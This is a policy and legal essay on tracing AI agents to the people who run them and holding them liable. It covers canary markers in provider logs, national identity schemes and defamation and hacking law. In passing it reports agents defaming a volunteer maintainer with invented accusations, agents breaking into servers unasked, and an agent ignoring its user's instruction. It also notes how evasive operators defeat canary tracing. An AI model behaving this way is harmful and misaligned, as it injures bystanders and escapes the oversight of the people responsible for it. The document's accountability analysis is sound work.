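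Weinstock expects some agents to become true wolves, with thousands of layers of agents giving each other work and no way to trace any of them to a person. Even if this happens, somebody will have started the first agent, and Weinstock accepts that the law has traditionally held that person responsible for whatever their agent creates. In many such cases, an owner would exist but be impossible to find.

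### Reasons to stay anonymous

People who run agents have some good reasons to hide their names. The most immediate is protection from angry crowds. Pike's reaction to a thank-you note was full of obscenities. The matplotlib operator, whose offense was much worse, complained of "the mob". Shambaugh took the danger seriously enough to keep the clues he had found to himself. An operator can owe a volunteer an apology and compensation without deserving threats from thousands of strangers, who might also identify the wrong person.

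Political speech has the strongest legal protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100. Stevens (1995), in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, struck down the law behind the fine and noted that the Federalist Papers had also been published under a pseudonym. The judgment described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", a line quoted in a summary by the FEC, the American election finance regulator.

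The judgment is narrower than that line suggests. Nobody had accused McIntyre of writing anything false or libellous, and Stevens said that the state's interest in preventing fraud and libel "stands on a different footing" and might justify a more limited identification rule. He also objected that making her sign the leaflet would reveal her own thoughts on a controversial subject. A post that the operator has never read doesn't reveal the operator's thoughts in the same way. Many scholars of American free speech law think it protects automated speech, so such a post may well be protected anyway. But it is hard to compare filling in a police form or sending 50 code changes overnight with handing out a leaflet.

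Whistleblowers may lose their jobs if their employers learn who they are, which is a strong reason for a person to publish documents anonymously. It is a much weaker reason to let an agent decide what to publish, because whistleblowers need people to believe them, and one accusation invented by the agent could discredit everything else they publish.

Some research only works if the people being studied don't know who, or what, is writing to them. The political scientist Kevin Munger used Twitter bots, some posing as white men and others as black men, to test whether a rebuke would reduce racist abuse. He hid his role from the people his bots wrote to but published the study under his own name. His bots also sent a set reply, so he knew what they would say. The matplotlib operator called their project a social experiment too, but it had neither safeguard.

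He and colleagues also argue that individuals and small firms have a real interest in not revealing their legal identity to every site their agents visit, because companies can exploit that information. Much of what these agents do is harmless, such as comparing prices. Rules against anonymity can also harm people who don't run agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that badly drafted rules for labelling bots could threaten online anonymity and lead sites to remove lawful posts by humans. A person wrongly suspected of being a bot might have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise.

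These reasons all protect the operator without making the agent's actions less harmful to the people affected. They are most convincing when the agent doesn't interact with anyone but the operator, or when the operator has read and chosen what it sends.

### Is anonymity careless in itself?

Withholding an operator's name does not make an agent more likely to publish something false. The Hand rule also does not include the chance of being caught, so it requires the same review from anonymous and named operators. On this view, anonymity gives an operator a selfish reason to be careless, but operating anonymously is not careless in itself.

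But anonymity can make the harm worse if it leaves the affected person with nobody to contact. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a quarter of the expected harm, or $25 a week, arises because people can't reach anyone to take a bad post down. An inbox that the operator checks for five minutes a week costs $5. Because that is less than the harm it would prevent, an operator who provides no way to make contact has failed to take a precaution the Hand rule requires.

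An anonymous operator could still be reachable by setting up an email account for complaints, linking to it from the agent's profile and having every message pause the agent. The matplotlib operator was more clearly at fault for being unreachable than for being anonymous, because Shambaugh had offered to deal with them anonymously, so they could have taken the post down and apologised on the first day without revealing who they were.

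An anonymous operator should take more care before the agent acts, for example by approving every message to a stranger, because some harm will be harder to repair. Even if the operator can be reached through an inbox, the affected person still can't easily claim compensation and has less reason to trust a correction from someone they can't identify. The operator should also keep complete logs, because people have little reason to believe an anonymous person's account without evidence.

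### Hidden from the public or from everyone

An operator can hide from the public while a hosting site, a model provider or a court can still find out who they are. This distinction is central to the argument of He et al., several of whom work for the organisations building China's national identity system for agents. They argue that an agent can be tied to a verified person without revealing that person to anyone it deals with.

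Most reasons for anonymity require only that the public doesn't know who someone is. If a person's name is in a sealed file, a mob can't use it to threaten them and a shop can't use it to build a profile. Hiding from everyone needs further justification. The matplotlib operator switched between model providers, which did nothing to protect them from a crowd on the internet. They may have wanted privacy from the providers, but the switching also made the agent's work harder to reconstruct.

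Operators can also have an incentive to take care when they are anonymous to the public. In the calculation, q is the chance that someone who can demand compensation finds the operator, whether or not the public learns the operator's name. If a court could identify a pseudonymous operator in 75% of cases, review would save that operator $3,120 a year, twice its cost. The operator would still avoid some public embarrassment, although one who kept the same pseudonym could lose the reputation attached to it.

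The hardest case is an operator whose main threat is the state. A sealed file doesn't protect a dissident if the government can open it. He et al. accept this, and say that nobody should give a state the power to unmask operators if judges can't restrain that state. Such an operator has good reason to hide from everyone, but strangers harmed by the agent would then have almost no remedy. The operator should therefore read everything before the agent sends it.

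## Making an agent traceable to its operator

Operators can make themselves easy to reach, and make sure a court could find them, without putting their names on anything the agent publishes. They can do some of this in ten minutes when they start the agent, but the rest depends on websites, model providers and governments.

### What an operator can do today

The operator of the bug-fixing agent could put this on its GitHub profile: "This account is an AI agent. A person approves every message. To complain or to stop it, write to this address, which a person checks daily." The label should also appear in each pull request, because a maintainer reviewing code may never open the profile.

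The agent should have no access to the complaints inbox, because it might answer or delete complaints itself. The address should also appear somewhere other than GitHub, in case GitHub suspends the account and hides the profile.

The agent should keep one name on every site for as long as it runs, even after a ban. The operator can also publish a public key on the first day and keep the matching private key away from the agent. If something goes wrong, the operator can sign an apology with it, and anyone can check that the apology came from the person who set up the agent. Shambaugh had to improvise a test for impostors after the attack.

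Labeling an agent can get it shut out of a project. The free game engine Godot automatically bans users of autonomous agents from its GitHub repository, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Godot to ban AI-generated code contributions and tighten contributor policies*. Contributors must also disclose any AI-assisted code and may not use AI-generated text when talking to other people. Leaving off the label to avoid the ban would trick volunteers into doing work they have refused to do, so the operator should pick a project that accepts agents.

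The label "AI-assisted" no longer gives a maintainer much information. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. A more useful label would show whether a person read the change before the agent submitted it, and whether that person will answer questions.

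### What sites and laws require

GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, don't allow bots to register accounts. A person must set up a "machine account", which only performs automated tasks, by accepting the terms and giving a valid email address. The owner is responsible for what the account does, even if other people also direct it. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

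GitHub doesn't require a real name for a free personal or machine account, and its account rules don't mention a public label or contact address. So an operator can follow the rules and still be unreachable, and GitHub may have little more than an email address.

Individual projects can add their own rules. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) describes limits that help maintainers manage the volume of contributions. Opening more accounts to get around such a limit would defeat its purpose and could also break GitHub's rule on free accounts.

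GitHub is also making it harder to put a false name on a change. The author's name on a commit (a saved set of changes) is usually text that the programmer's software fills in. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Ties Every Commit to the Account That Pushed It* that GitHub is testing, with some business customers, a feature that also records which logged-in account uploaded the commit. Projects can block uploads when the details don't match. Someone still has to establish which person is behind the account.

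Disclosure laws mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with an AI. In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) names AI agents alongside chatbots as systems the rules should make more transparent. Developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's examples include bots on social networks, and that the rules have a narrow exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious.

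According to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, this duty falls on the "provider" of the AI system. In the Act, that roughly means the system's developer, not the company hosting the model. It is less clear who has the duty when a hobbyist combines free agent software with someone else's model. A reply to a maintainer looks like direct interaction, but a blog post is harder to classify. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that other parts of Article 50 cover deepfakes and certain published texts.

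California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrower. It prohibits misleading someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. The matplotlib agent was neither selling anything nor campaigning, so the law would not have applied to its attack.

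The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), a bill to widen the law, would have required bots to disclose that they are bots at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to BillTrack50. It stalled in committee in August 2025. California has since passed a separate law on customer service chatbots, *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026).

Neither Article 50(1) nor California's bot law requires an agent to identify its operator. By contrast, California's rules for automated phone calls require a live human voice to first give the name, address and telephone number of any business the call represents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An agent's first message to a stranger could similarly give a pseudonym and a working email address for its operator.

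### Why the evidence doesn't meet

Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts insulting a maintainer and has no contact address. The maintainer has the text of the insults, the account name and the times. GitHub also has an email address and login records. The model provider has the text of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the time, the session and the customer's account.

When the agent insulted the maintainer, the provider may have been serving thousands of sessions about pull requests. The provider could name the account if it knew which session to check. The maintainer can describe the harm but can't identify the session, and may not even know which provider to ask.

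Providers could search their logs for the insult. That might work if the software posted the model's words unchanged, but it would not help much with an agent that overloads a website or fills in a form. Readers also paste notorious posts into chatbots to ask about them, so the provider would have to distinguish the session that produced the insult from these later ones.

Chocron and colleagues compare tracing each incident by hand to cataloguing software flaws. The American standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 reported flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew.

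### Tracing an agent with a planted marker

Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive marker, which they call a canary, into something the agent is about to read. The marker then turns up in the provider's logs. For the bug-fixing agent, the trace would go like this:

1. The maintainer reports the agent to a body authorised to request traces, such as GitHub's abuse team or the police.
2. That body replies to the agent's comment and includes a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
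3. The agent reads the reply. Its software sends the text to the model, so the provider now has the code in its log. The investigator notes the time.
4. The investigator sends the code and a narrow time window to every provider taking part.
5. Each provider searches only the sessions active in that window. The search runs inside the provider's own systems, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations.
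6. The provider with a match looks up the account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account itself, or give the name to the authorities under legal process.

An agent that doesn't read messages from strangers is harder to trace. The investigator has to predict which page or file it will open next and place the marker there, along with an alert that records when the agent reads it. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate an innocent customer either.

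#### Detection figures

Reference codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. The team recovered every code it put into a conversation or into a server's response during a hacking exercise. The main difficulty was getting the code to the model, because agent software often strips or summarises a web page before the model sees it. Even when another language model had extracted the page's content, the best-placed visible markers reached the model more than 60% of the time.

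Exact codes can also get lost in ordinary use, for instance when a telephone agent mishears one. The team therefore tested a second type of marker based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Any one of these traits appears in many sessions, so the investigator secretly picks a combination. The provider uses software to detect the traits and reports a match if a session contains at least *m* of the *k* traits the investigator chose.

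The choice of *m* is a trade-off. If each trait appears independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least *m* of them is

P = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed from j = m to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j traits from k. Suppose, with invented figures, that each trait appears in 10% of ordinary conversations, and that the software detects a planted trait 90% of the time. Requiring all five of five traits would wrongly match only one ordinary conversation in 100,000, but it would find the right one just 59% of the time. Requiring any three of the five would find the right one 99% of the time and wrongly match about one ordinary conversation in 117.

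The real results show the same trade-off:

| Test | Traits required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If a large provider had 10,000 sessions active in the window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches along with the right one. Even the strictest setting in the table would produce about 20. The investigator could run a second trace with new traits and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the errors in the two rounds were unrelated, this would leave about two innocent matches and still find the right account 93% of the time. In practice, some errors would repeat, and a business running hundreds of sessions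 at once would often match by chance.

Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a shortlist for staff to review. That review also intrudes on privacy, since employees may have to read innocent customers' sessions. An exact code largely avoids this problem, so investigators should try one first.

The team used synthetic conversations and custom-built hacking exercises, and did not test any provider's live service. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method is much less dependable against operators who try to avoid being traced than against careless ones. When the team simulated an operator trying to avoid being traced, detection at the settings in the table that require three or four of five traits fell as low as 19.2% for conversations but stayed at 93.9% or above for web pages.

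#### What the method can't reach

If an operator runs the model on their own hardware, no provider has a record of the agent's calls, so the method can't trace it. If the model runs at a provider, that provider has to keep logs, take part in the scheme and answer quickly. The matplotlib operator used several providers, so an investigator would have had to ask all of them or guess which one was handling the agent's replies at the time. Even a successful trace only identifies an account, which someone may have stolen or opened with false details.

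People could also misuse the system. A company might pose as a victim to find out who runs an agent that criticises it. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorised bodies, limit how many each can make, and record them for audit. Staff would review each match before acting on it. The provider can also suspend an account without telling the investigator whose it is, which is often enough for someone who just wants the agent to stop.

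### Identifiers that agents carry

A canary trace begins only after someone notices a problem, but an agent identifier is a credential the agent always carries, so a site can check it before letting the agent do anything. Identifiers differ in who issues them and what they connect to the agent's actions.

| Identifier | Issued by | What it connects to the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine account | A site such as GitHub | An account and an email address |
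| Signed web request | The company running the agent service | That company's agent |
| Cloud agent identity | A cloud company such as Google or Alibaba | One agent in a customer's account |
| "On-behalf-of" credential | A login service | The agent, its user and what the user has allowed |
| National credential | A government body | A verified person, without the name |

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests with a private key. The receiving site can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT agent. The signature doesn't by itself show which customer sent the agent, so a victim would still need OpenAI's help to identify that customer.

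An international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials should list what it may do and expire after a set time, and the agent should not be able to pass them to another agent. The operator has to renew the credentials when the agent or its model changes. These measures should let people check who they are dealing with, work out afterwards which agent acted and for whom, and stop an agent that is causing harm. A practical problem with this principle is that some systems create and delete helper agents so quickly that permanent identifiers don't suit them.

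*How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical break-in that shows why a name an agent gives itself isn't enough to trace it to its operator. To speed up a slow internet connection, a user's agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents, and together they connect to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that apparently approved the connection. A useful identifier would have left a record that outlasted the agent, and would have covered its copies and helpers.

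The paper uses the term "thin identity" for tying every action of an AI to some human principal, and compares this to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. A court must know whose agent acted before it can consider whether that person was at fault, though thin identity doesn't itself show fault. The paper also calls for "thick identity", which would distinguish agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise the agents themselves. Judging whether an operator took reasonable care requires thin identity but not thick identity.

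To provide both, *How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a company run by AIs but owned by identifiable people. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would be traceable to the owners. The paper argues that too few people would probably adopt this voluntarily, because anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to keep it hard to trace. Making it compulsory would also be difficult. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, and lists identity standards among the infrastructure still missing.

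### Splitting the link between two agencies

Any organisation that holds a complete list of agents and their operators can misuse it or lose it to a thief. China's national agent-identity system, which He and colleagues describe, divides the list between two government agencies. The system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and their paper contains no results from real use. Someone who wants to register an agent goes through these steps:

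1. They open an app from the State Information Center, a government body, which sends them to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry checks their face and legal identity. It sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. Any other organisation that used the service would get a different number for the same person.
3. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The Center records the public key against the reference number and issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person.
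4. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents fresh proof based on that credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.

Afterwards the ministry can match the number to a person but doesn't know about the agent, while the Center can match it to the agent but doesn't know the person. The service can identify only the agent that called it. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding.

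To trace an agent, a court or law enforcement body first orders the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to identify the person behind that number. Only the body making the orders sees both the agent and the person's name. Someone who stole one agency's database would not be able to match agents to names.

The Center can also cancel an agent's credential without learning who owns the agent. Services that check credentials will then refuse the agent's next request. This could help a victim more than learning the owner's name, but only authorised government agencies can request a cancellation. The paper leaves open which agencies qualify and how an owner could appeal.

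#### What splitting doesn't prevent

The state can compel both agencies, and nothing technical stops it from making improper requests or tracing people in bulk. The Ministry of Public Security, which holds one half of the link, also runs the police, who are likely to be among those asking for traces. Nobody tells people when they are traced. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a complete trace. He and colleagues admit all of this except the point about the police, and decline to judge whether Chinese courts constrain the authorities well enough.

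The system does not cover every agent or action. Registration is voluntary, and many services may not require it. An agent can also cause harm without presenting its credential, for example by publishing on its own blog. People may pay or pressure others to register agents for them, in which case a trace would lead to a real person who never controlled the agent. Someone who has passed the identity check once can register any number of agents this way.

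#### Other ways to divide the power

In a threshold system, a minimum number of key holders, such as three out of five, must cooperate cryptographically to run a trace. Two dishonest holders couldn't trace anyone, and a trace could still go ahead if two were unavailable. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse than their own design, because an improper trace without enough holders is computationally impossible. However, a government would probably appoint the holders, who would have to manage and replace keys on a national scale.

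Another option is a digital wallet, such as the European Union's, in which people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. The wallet protects them well against the state. But an operator who has caused harm can refuse to reveal anything, so the wallet does not help the victim.

### Weighing surveillance against recourse

The right choice depends partly on whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to operators' privacy. He et al. argue that holding names in escrow with the state makes sense when companies are the main threat, because the companies never receive the names. When the state is the main threat, they favour leaving credentials with the user. They also warn that a power created for serious crimes tends to spread to minor ones. To counter this, they propose independent oversight, tracing permissions that expire unless renewed, and published statistics.

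These safeguards make recourse slower and more expensive. Requiring two legal orders is reasonable when an agent has robbed a company, but few volunteers could get them over an insulting blog post. Hobbyists' agents are most likely to cause small harms like this, so victims need a cheaper remedy that doesn't reveal anyone's name. A site or registry could forward a complaint to the hidden operator and pause the agent if nobody answers by the next day. The victim could still go to court for compensation. The site or registry would need some protection against false complaints, perhaps by having a person review each one before pausing an agent.

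| Option | Who can learn the operator's name | What triggers it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name on the profile | Everyone | Nothing, since it is always visible | Operators who give a false name |
| Pseudonym and monitored inbox | Whoever the operator tells | The operator's decision | Operators who ignore complaints |
| Site account | The site, if it has more than an email address, and a court that orders disclosure | A legal order | Accounts opened with false details |
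| Canary trace | The model provider, and authorities with legal power | An authorised request after harm | Self-hosted models and providers that don't take part |
| A-corp | Anyone able to find out who owns it | An action carrying its certificate | Agents outside the scheme and owners acting as a front |
| Split between two agencies | An authority that can compel both | Two legal orders | Unregistered agents, unchecked actions and people acting as a front |
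| Threshold system | An authority with enough key holders | Cooperation by the required number | Much the same |
| User-held wallet | Whoever the user shows it to | The user's decision | Anyone who refuses |

A pseudonym with a monitored inbox works well as a public identity for an ordinary hobbyist in a country with reliable courts. The operator can register the model provider and GitHub accounts with their real details, use one provider at a time, and record each change of provider. A court could then use the records to identify the operator without their name being exposed to a crowd. The matplotlib operator could have done this with the accounts they already needed to run the agent.

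## Who is liable in law

Even when a court can identify an agent's operator, the person harmed needs a legal reason why that operator should pay. The rules differ between countries and between American states. Most disputes so far are American, but a Canadian tribunal and a Singapore court have made two of the most useful decisions.

### From the agent's act to a person

Lawyers normally use "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as an employee or an estate agent. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. The law firm Dickinson Wright's overview *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law that treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

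American employers are generally liable for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. They can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the employee was on a "frolic" of their own. The law firm Dickinson Wright argues that a company can't use this defense for its software, and concludes that a company that uses an AI tool is responsible for what the tool does.

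That conclusion fits contracts and statements to customers better than it fits accidents. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail usually hasn't been negligent, even though the car was their instrument. The same is true of a careful operator whose agent misbehaves.

Some claims also require intent, and an agent can do things its operator never intended. The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay think courts can handle this without making AI a legal person. According to an article on Mondaq, they note that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. They propose considering how far the agent went beyond its directions, whether it pursued its goal past obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behavior, and where it was running.

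No court has adopted this as a test. The matplotlib agent would score highly on the first two, since it went from fixing code to attacking a maintainer and kept going after a rejection. But that mainly shows the agent's conduct looked deliberate, and a court would still have to decide whether to treat the operator as having intended it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after travelling. When he sought the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

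The decision does not bind American courts, and the Mondaq article calls it a straightforward consumer dispute, but it is good evidence that an organisation will struggle to deny responsibility for its own chatbot. It is less useful to people who are not customers, because Moffatt was a customer relying on what the company told him. Scott Shambaugh was not a customer of the person operating the agent in the matplotlib case, so he would first have to show that the operator owed him a duty.

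### Contracts made by agents

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can make binding contracts even if no person reviews the deal. If an agent clicks "I agree" or places an order, the operator has probably agreed. Sebastian Heyneman's agent accepted a sponsorship deal in Davos while he slept. The Act might have bound him, although Swiss law could well have governed the deal.

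Liability is harder to settle when the agent makes an obvious mistake. Singapore's courts considered this problem for an older kind of software in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case IMDA discusses. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut it off from market prices. As a result, a trading program belonging to another firm, B2C2, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known they were a mistake.

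The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a gross error.

Neither approach works well for an AI agent. The programmer's state of mind is a poor guide to a choice that no programmer considered, and an operator could disown any deal they regretted by pointing out that no programmer had considered it. The dissenting judge's approach would make it hard to know which deals will stand. Operators can avoid some of this uncertainty by settling the matter in advance. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent makes purchases that people review only once a week. The company could negotiate a contractual right to cancel any purchase within a week.

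### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code covering lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The word "used" is broad enough to cover a hobbyist.

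A letter to California's governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), argued that injured people would have no recourse if courts accepted this defence. It also said that even the bill's opponents agreed with the principle.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that someone else shares the fault. The claimant must still prove every element of their claim, so the law doesn't create strict liability.

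Under California's AB 316, an operator can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Operators may be able to bring back much of the banned argument this way. Foreseeability is harder to argue, though, because the operator has to show what a reasonable person would have expected from an agent with the permissions it was given. AB 316 therefore shifts the dispute towards the operator's own choices, which is probably its main value. It applies only to civil cases in California and doesn't affect prosecutions.

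### Negligence claims by strangers

Breaches by AI agents would most likely lead to negligence claims, according to the Cyprus Mail. Even if an operator clearly took too little care, the claimant can still lose on duty, causation or proof.

In Singapore, one party owes another a duty of care only if their relationship is sufficiently close, which lawyers call proximity. IMDA's working group doubted whether the company that built Alice's assistant was close enough to the cloud provider and the people whose data leaked, because accepting this might mean the company owed a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that whoever controls where and how an agent runs should have its potential victims in mind. Their argument seems stronger against an operator who directs an agent at an identifiable group. The matplotlib operator sent an agent to volunteer-run projects, so their maintainers were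 the obvious people it might harm.

American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger through negligence claims, and they restrict claims for distress alone. Shambaugh mostly lost time and peace of mind, which negligence law protects poorly. A company whose database an agent deleted might have a stronger claim, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

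To prove causation, the claimant has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. An operator who skipped review shouldn't be able to rely on saying they would have approved the post anyway, because the question is what would have happened if they had acted reasonably, and a reasonable reviewer would have rejected it. It is harder to answer an operator who blames the model's training or a flaw in the agent software. Several causes can contribute to the same harm, and IMDA's group expected courts to have difficulty dividing the blame.

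Logs may help a court, but the agent's written reasoning in them can be unreliable. In Alice's case, it indicated that the agent knew about her instruction and disregarded it, which suggests that a better-worded prompt would not have helped. But this reasoning is text generated by the model, and it may omit or misstate what led to the action. A court should probably give more weight to the record of what the agent read and did than to its reasoning.

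The claimant also needs access to those records. The transcripts may be on the operator's disk, while the software and training data belong to companies that treat them as trade secrets. Some members of IMDA's group thought it could be almost impossible for a claimant to find out exactly what had gone wrong. Others thought courts would cope, as they have with other complicated products.

This difficulty is smaller when the claim concerns supervision. To show that the operator let the agent publish without review, Shambaugh would need the agent's settings and the operator's timestamped messages, but not an explanation of why the model produced an attack. American courts can order the parties to a lawsuit to produce such records, and an operator who deletes them after a complaint risks penalties for destroying evidence.

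### Defamation by an agent

Defamation is the more natural claim when an agent attacks someone's reputation. The claimant must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them that damages their reputation. In the United States, they must also prove fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the claimant is.

Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision, a private person suing for defamation generally has to show at least negligence. Public officials and public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. That standard comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

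An operator who never read the post would probably defeat a claim by a senator or celebrity, because the operator can't have doubted a statement they hadn't seen. If the claimant is a private person, not reading the post may itself be negligent. A volunteer maintainer is probably a private person, although an operator might argue that a maintainer who takes a prominent part in a public dispute about AI has become a public figure for that dispute.

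Deliberate ignorance is riskier, because the Supreme Court has held that purposely avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. That holding might apply to an operator who had reason to think the agent was inventing accusations and stopped reading its posts to avoid finding out.

Liability also depends on the content of the post. American law generally protects opinions, and much of what the matplotlib agent wrote was opinion. Calling a maintainer hypocritical, or attributing a rejection to "ego and insecurity", is unfair but hard to prove false. The facts the agent invented in its posts would be a better basis for a claim, if they damaged the maintainer's reputation. An agent that accuses someone of theft would leave its operator much more exposed to liability.

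#### Once someone tells the operator

A complaint makes the operator's position worse, because they can no longer say they didn't know about the post. In *Hellar v. Bianco*, a 1952 California case, someone had written on the wall of a tavern's men's room that a named woman was promiscuous. Her husband phoned the bartender and asked him to remove it within half an hour. The bartender said he would do it when he got around to it, and it was still there later that evening. The appeals court held that a jury could find the owners had republished the insult by knowingly leaving it up after a reasonable chance to remove it.

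The tavern's owners hadn't written anything on the wall, whereas the operator's own tool wrote the post, on a blog the operator controls. Deleting a post also takes less effort than scrubbing a wall. The matplotlib operator heard about the negative feedback from the agent, and the post stayed up. If the operator then read the post, or could easily have done so, it is hard to see why they should get more time to remove it than the bartender.

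But an operator can know that a post exists without knowing it is false, so a complaint should identify the statements that are wrong and include the evidence. In *Sullivan*, the court also held that a newspaper's failure to retract after a demand was not enough to prove actual malice.

Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from most claims over what other people post. GitHub could probably rely on it. The operator would have more trouble because nobody else wrote the post, though courts haven't fully settled how the statute applies to text from a model.

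English law is stricter on publishers. A claimant there doesn't normally have to prove fault but must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. An operator whose agent writes about people abroad may face such rules too.

### When an agent breaks into a computer

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a civil claimant must show, among other things, that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer" without authorisation or exceeded their authorisation. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

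The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of OpenAI's incidents would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

However, an employee who broke into Hugging Face would have meant to do so, whereas nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break in. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

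Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it didn't know this might happen. After several incidents, letting it happen again is at least "knowing".

Kajunju is right that surprise is no longer a good excuse, but his argument doesn't seem to prove intent. An operator may know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that their own agent is breaking into a particular server. Ignoring a known risk is usually called recklessness. The CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they gained access intentionally. According to law firms cited by the Cyprus Mail, no court has yet decided how to find intent when an AI program broke in without anyone asking it to.

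An operator is easier to prosecute once they know what their agent has done. If they read in the log that it got into a server with a stranger's password, and they let it carry on, they have the knowledge that prosecutors otherwise struggle to prove.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An appeals court considered a related question on 4 August 2026. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

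Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined to label its assistant's traffic so that Amazon could block it. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, although she found it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

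The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person accessing Amazon was the user. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win against Perplexity under either law. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked for a larger panel to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

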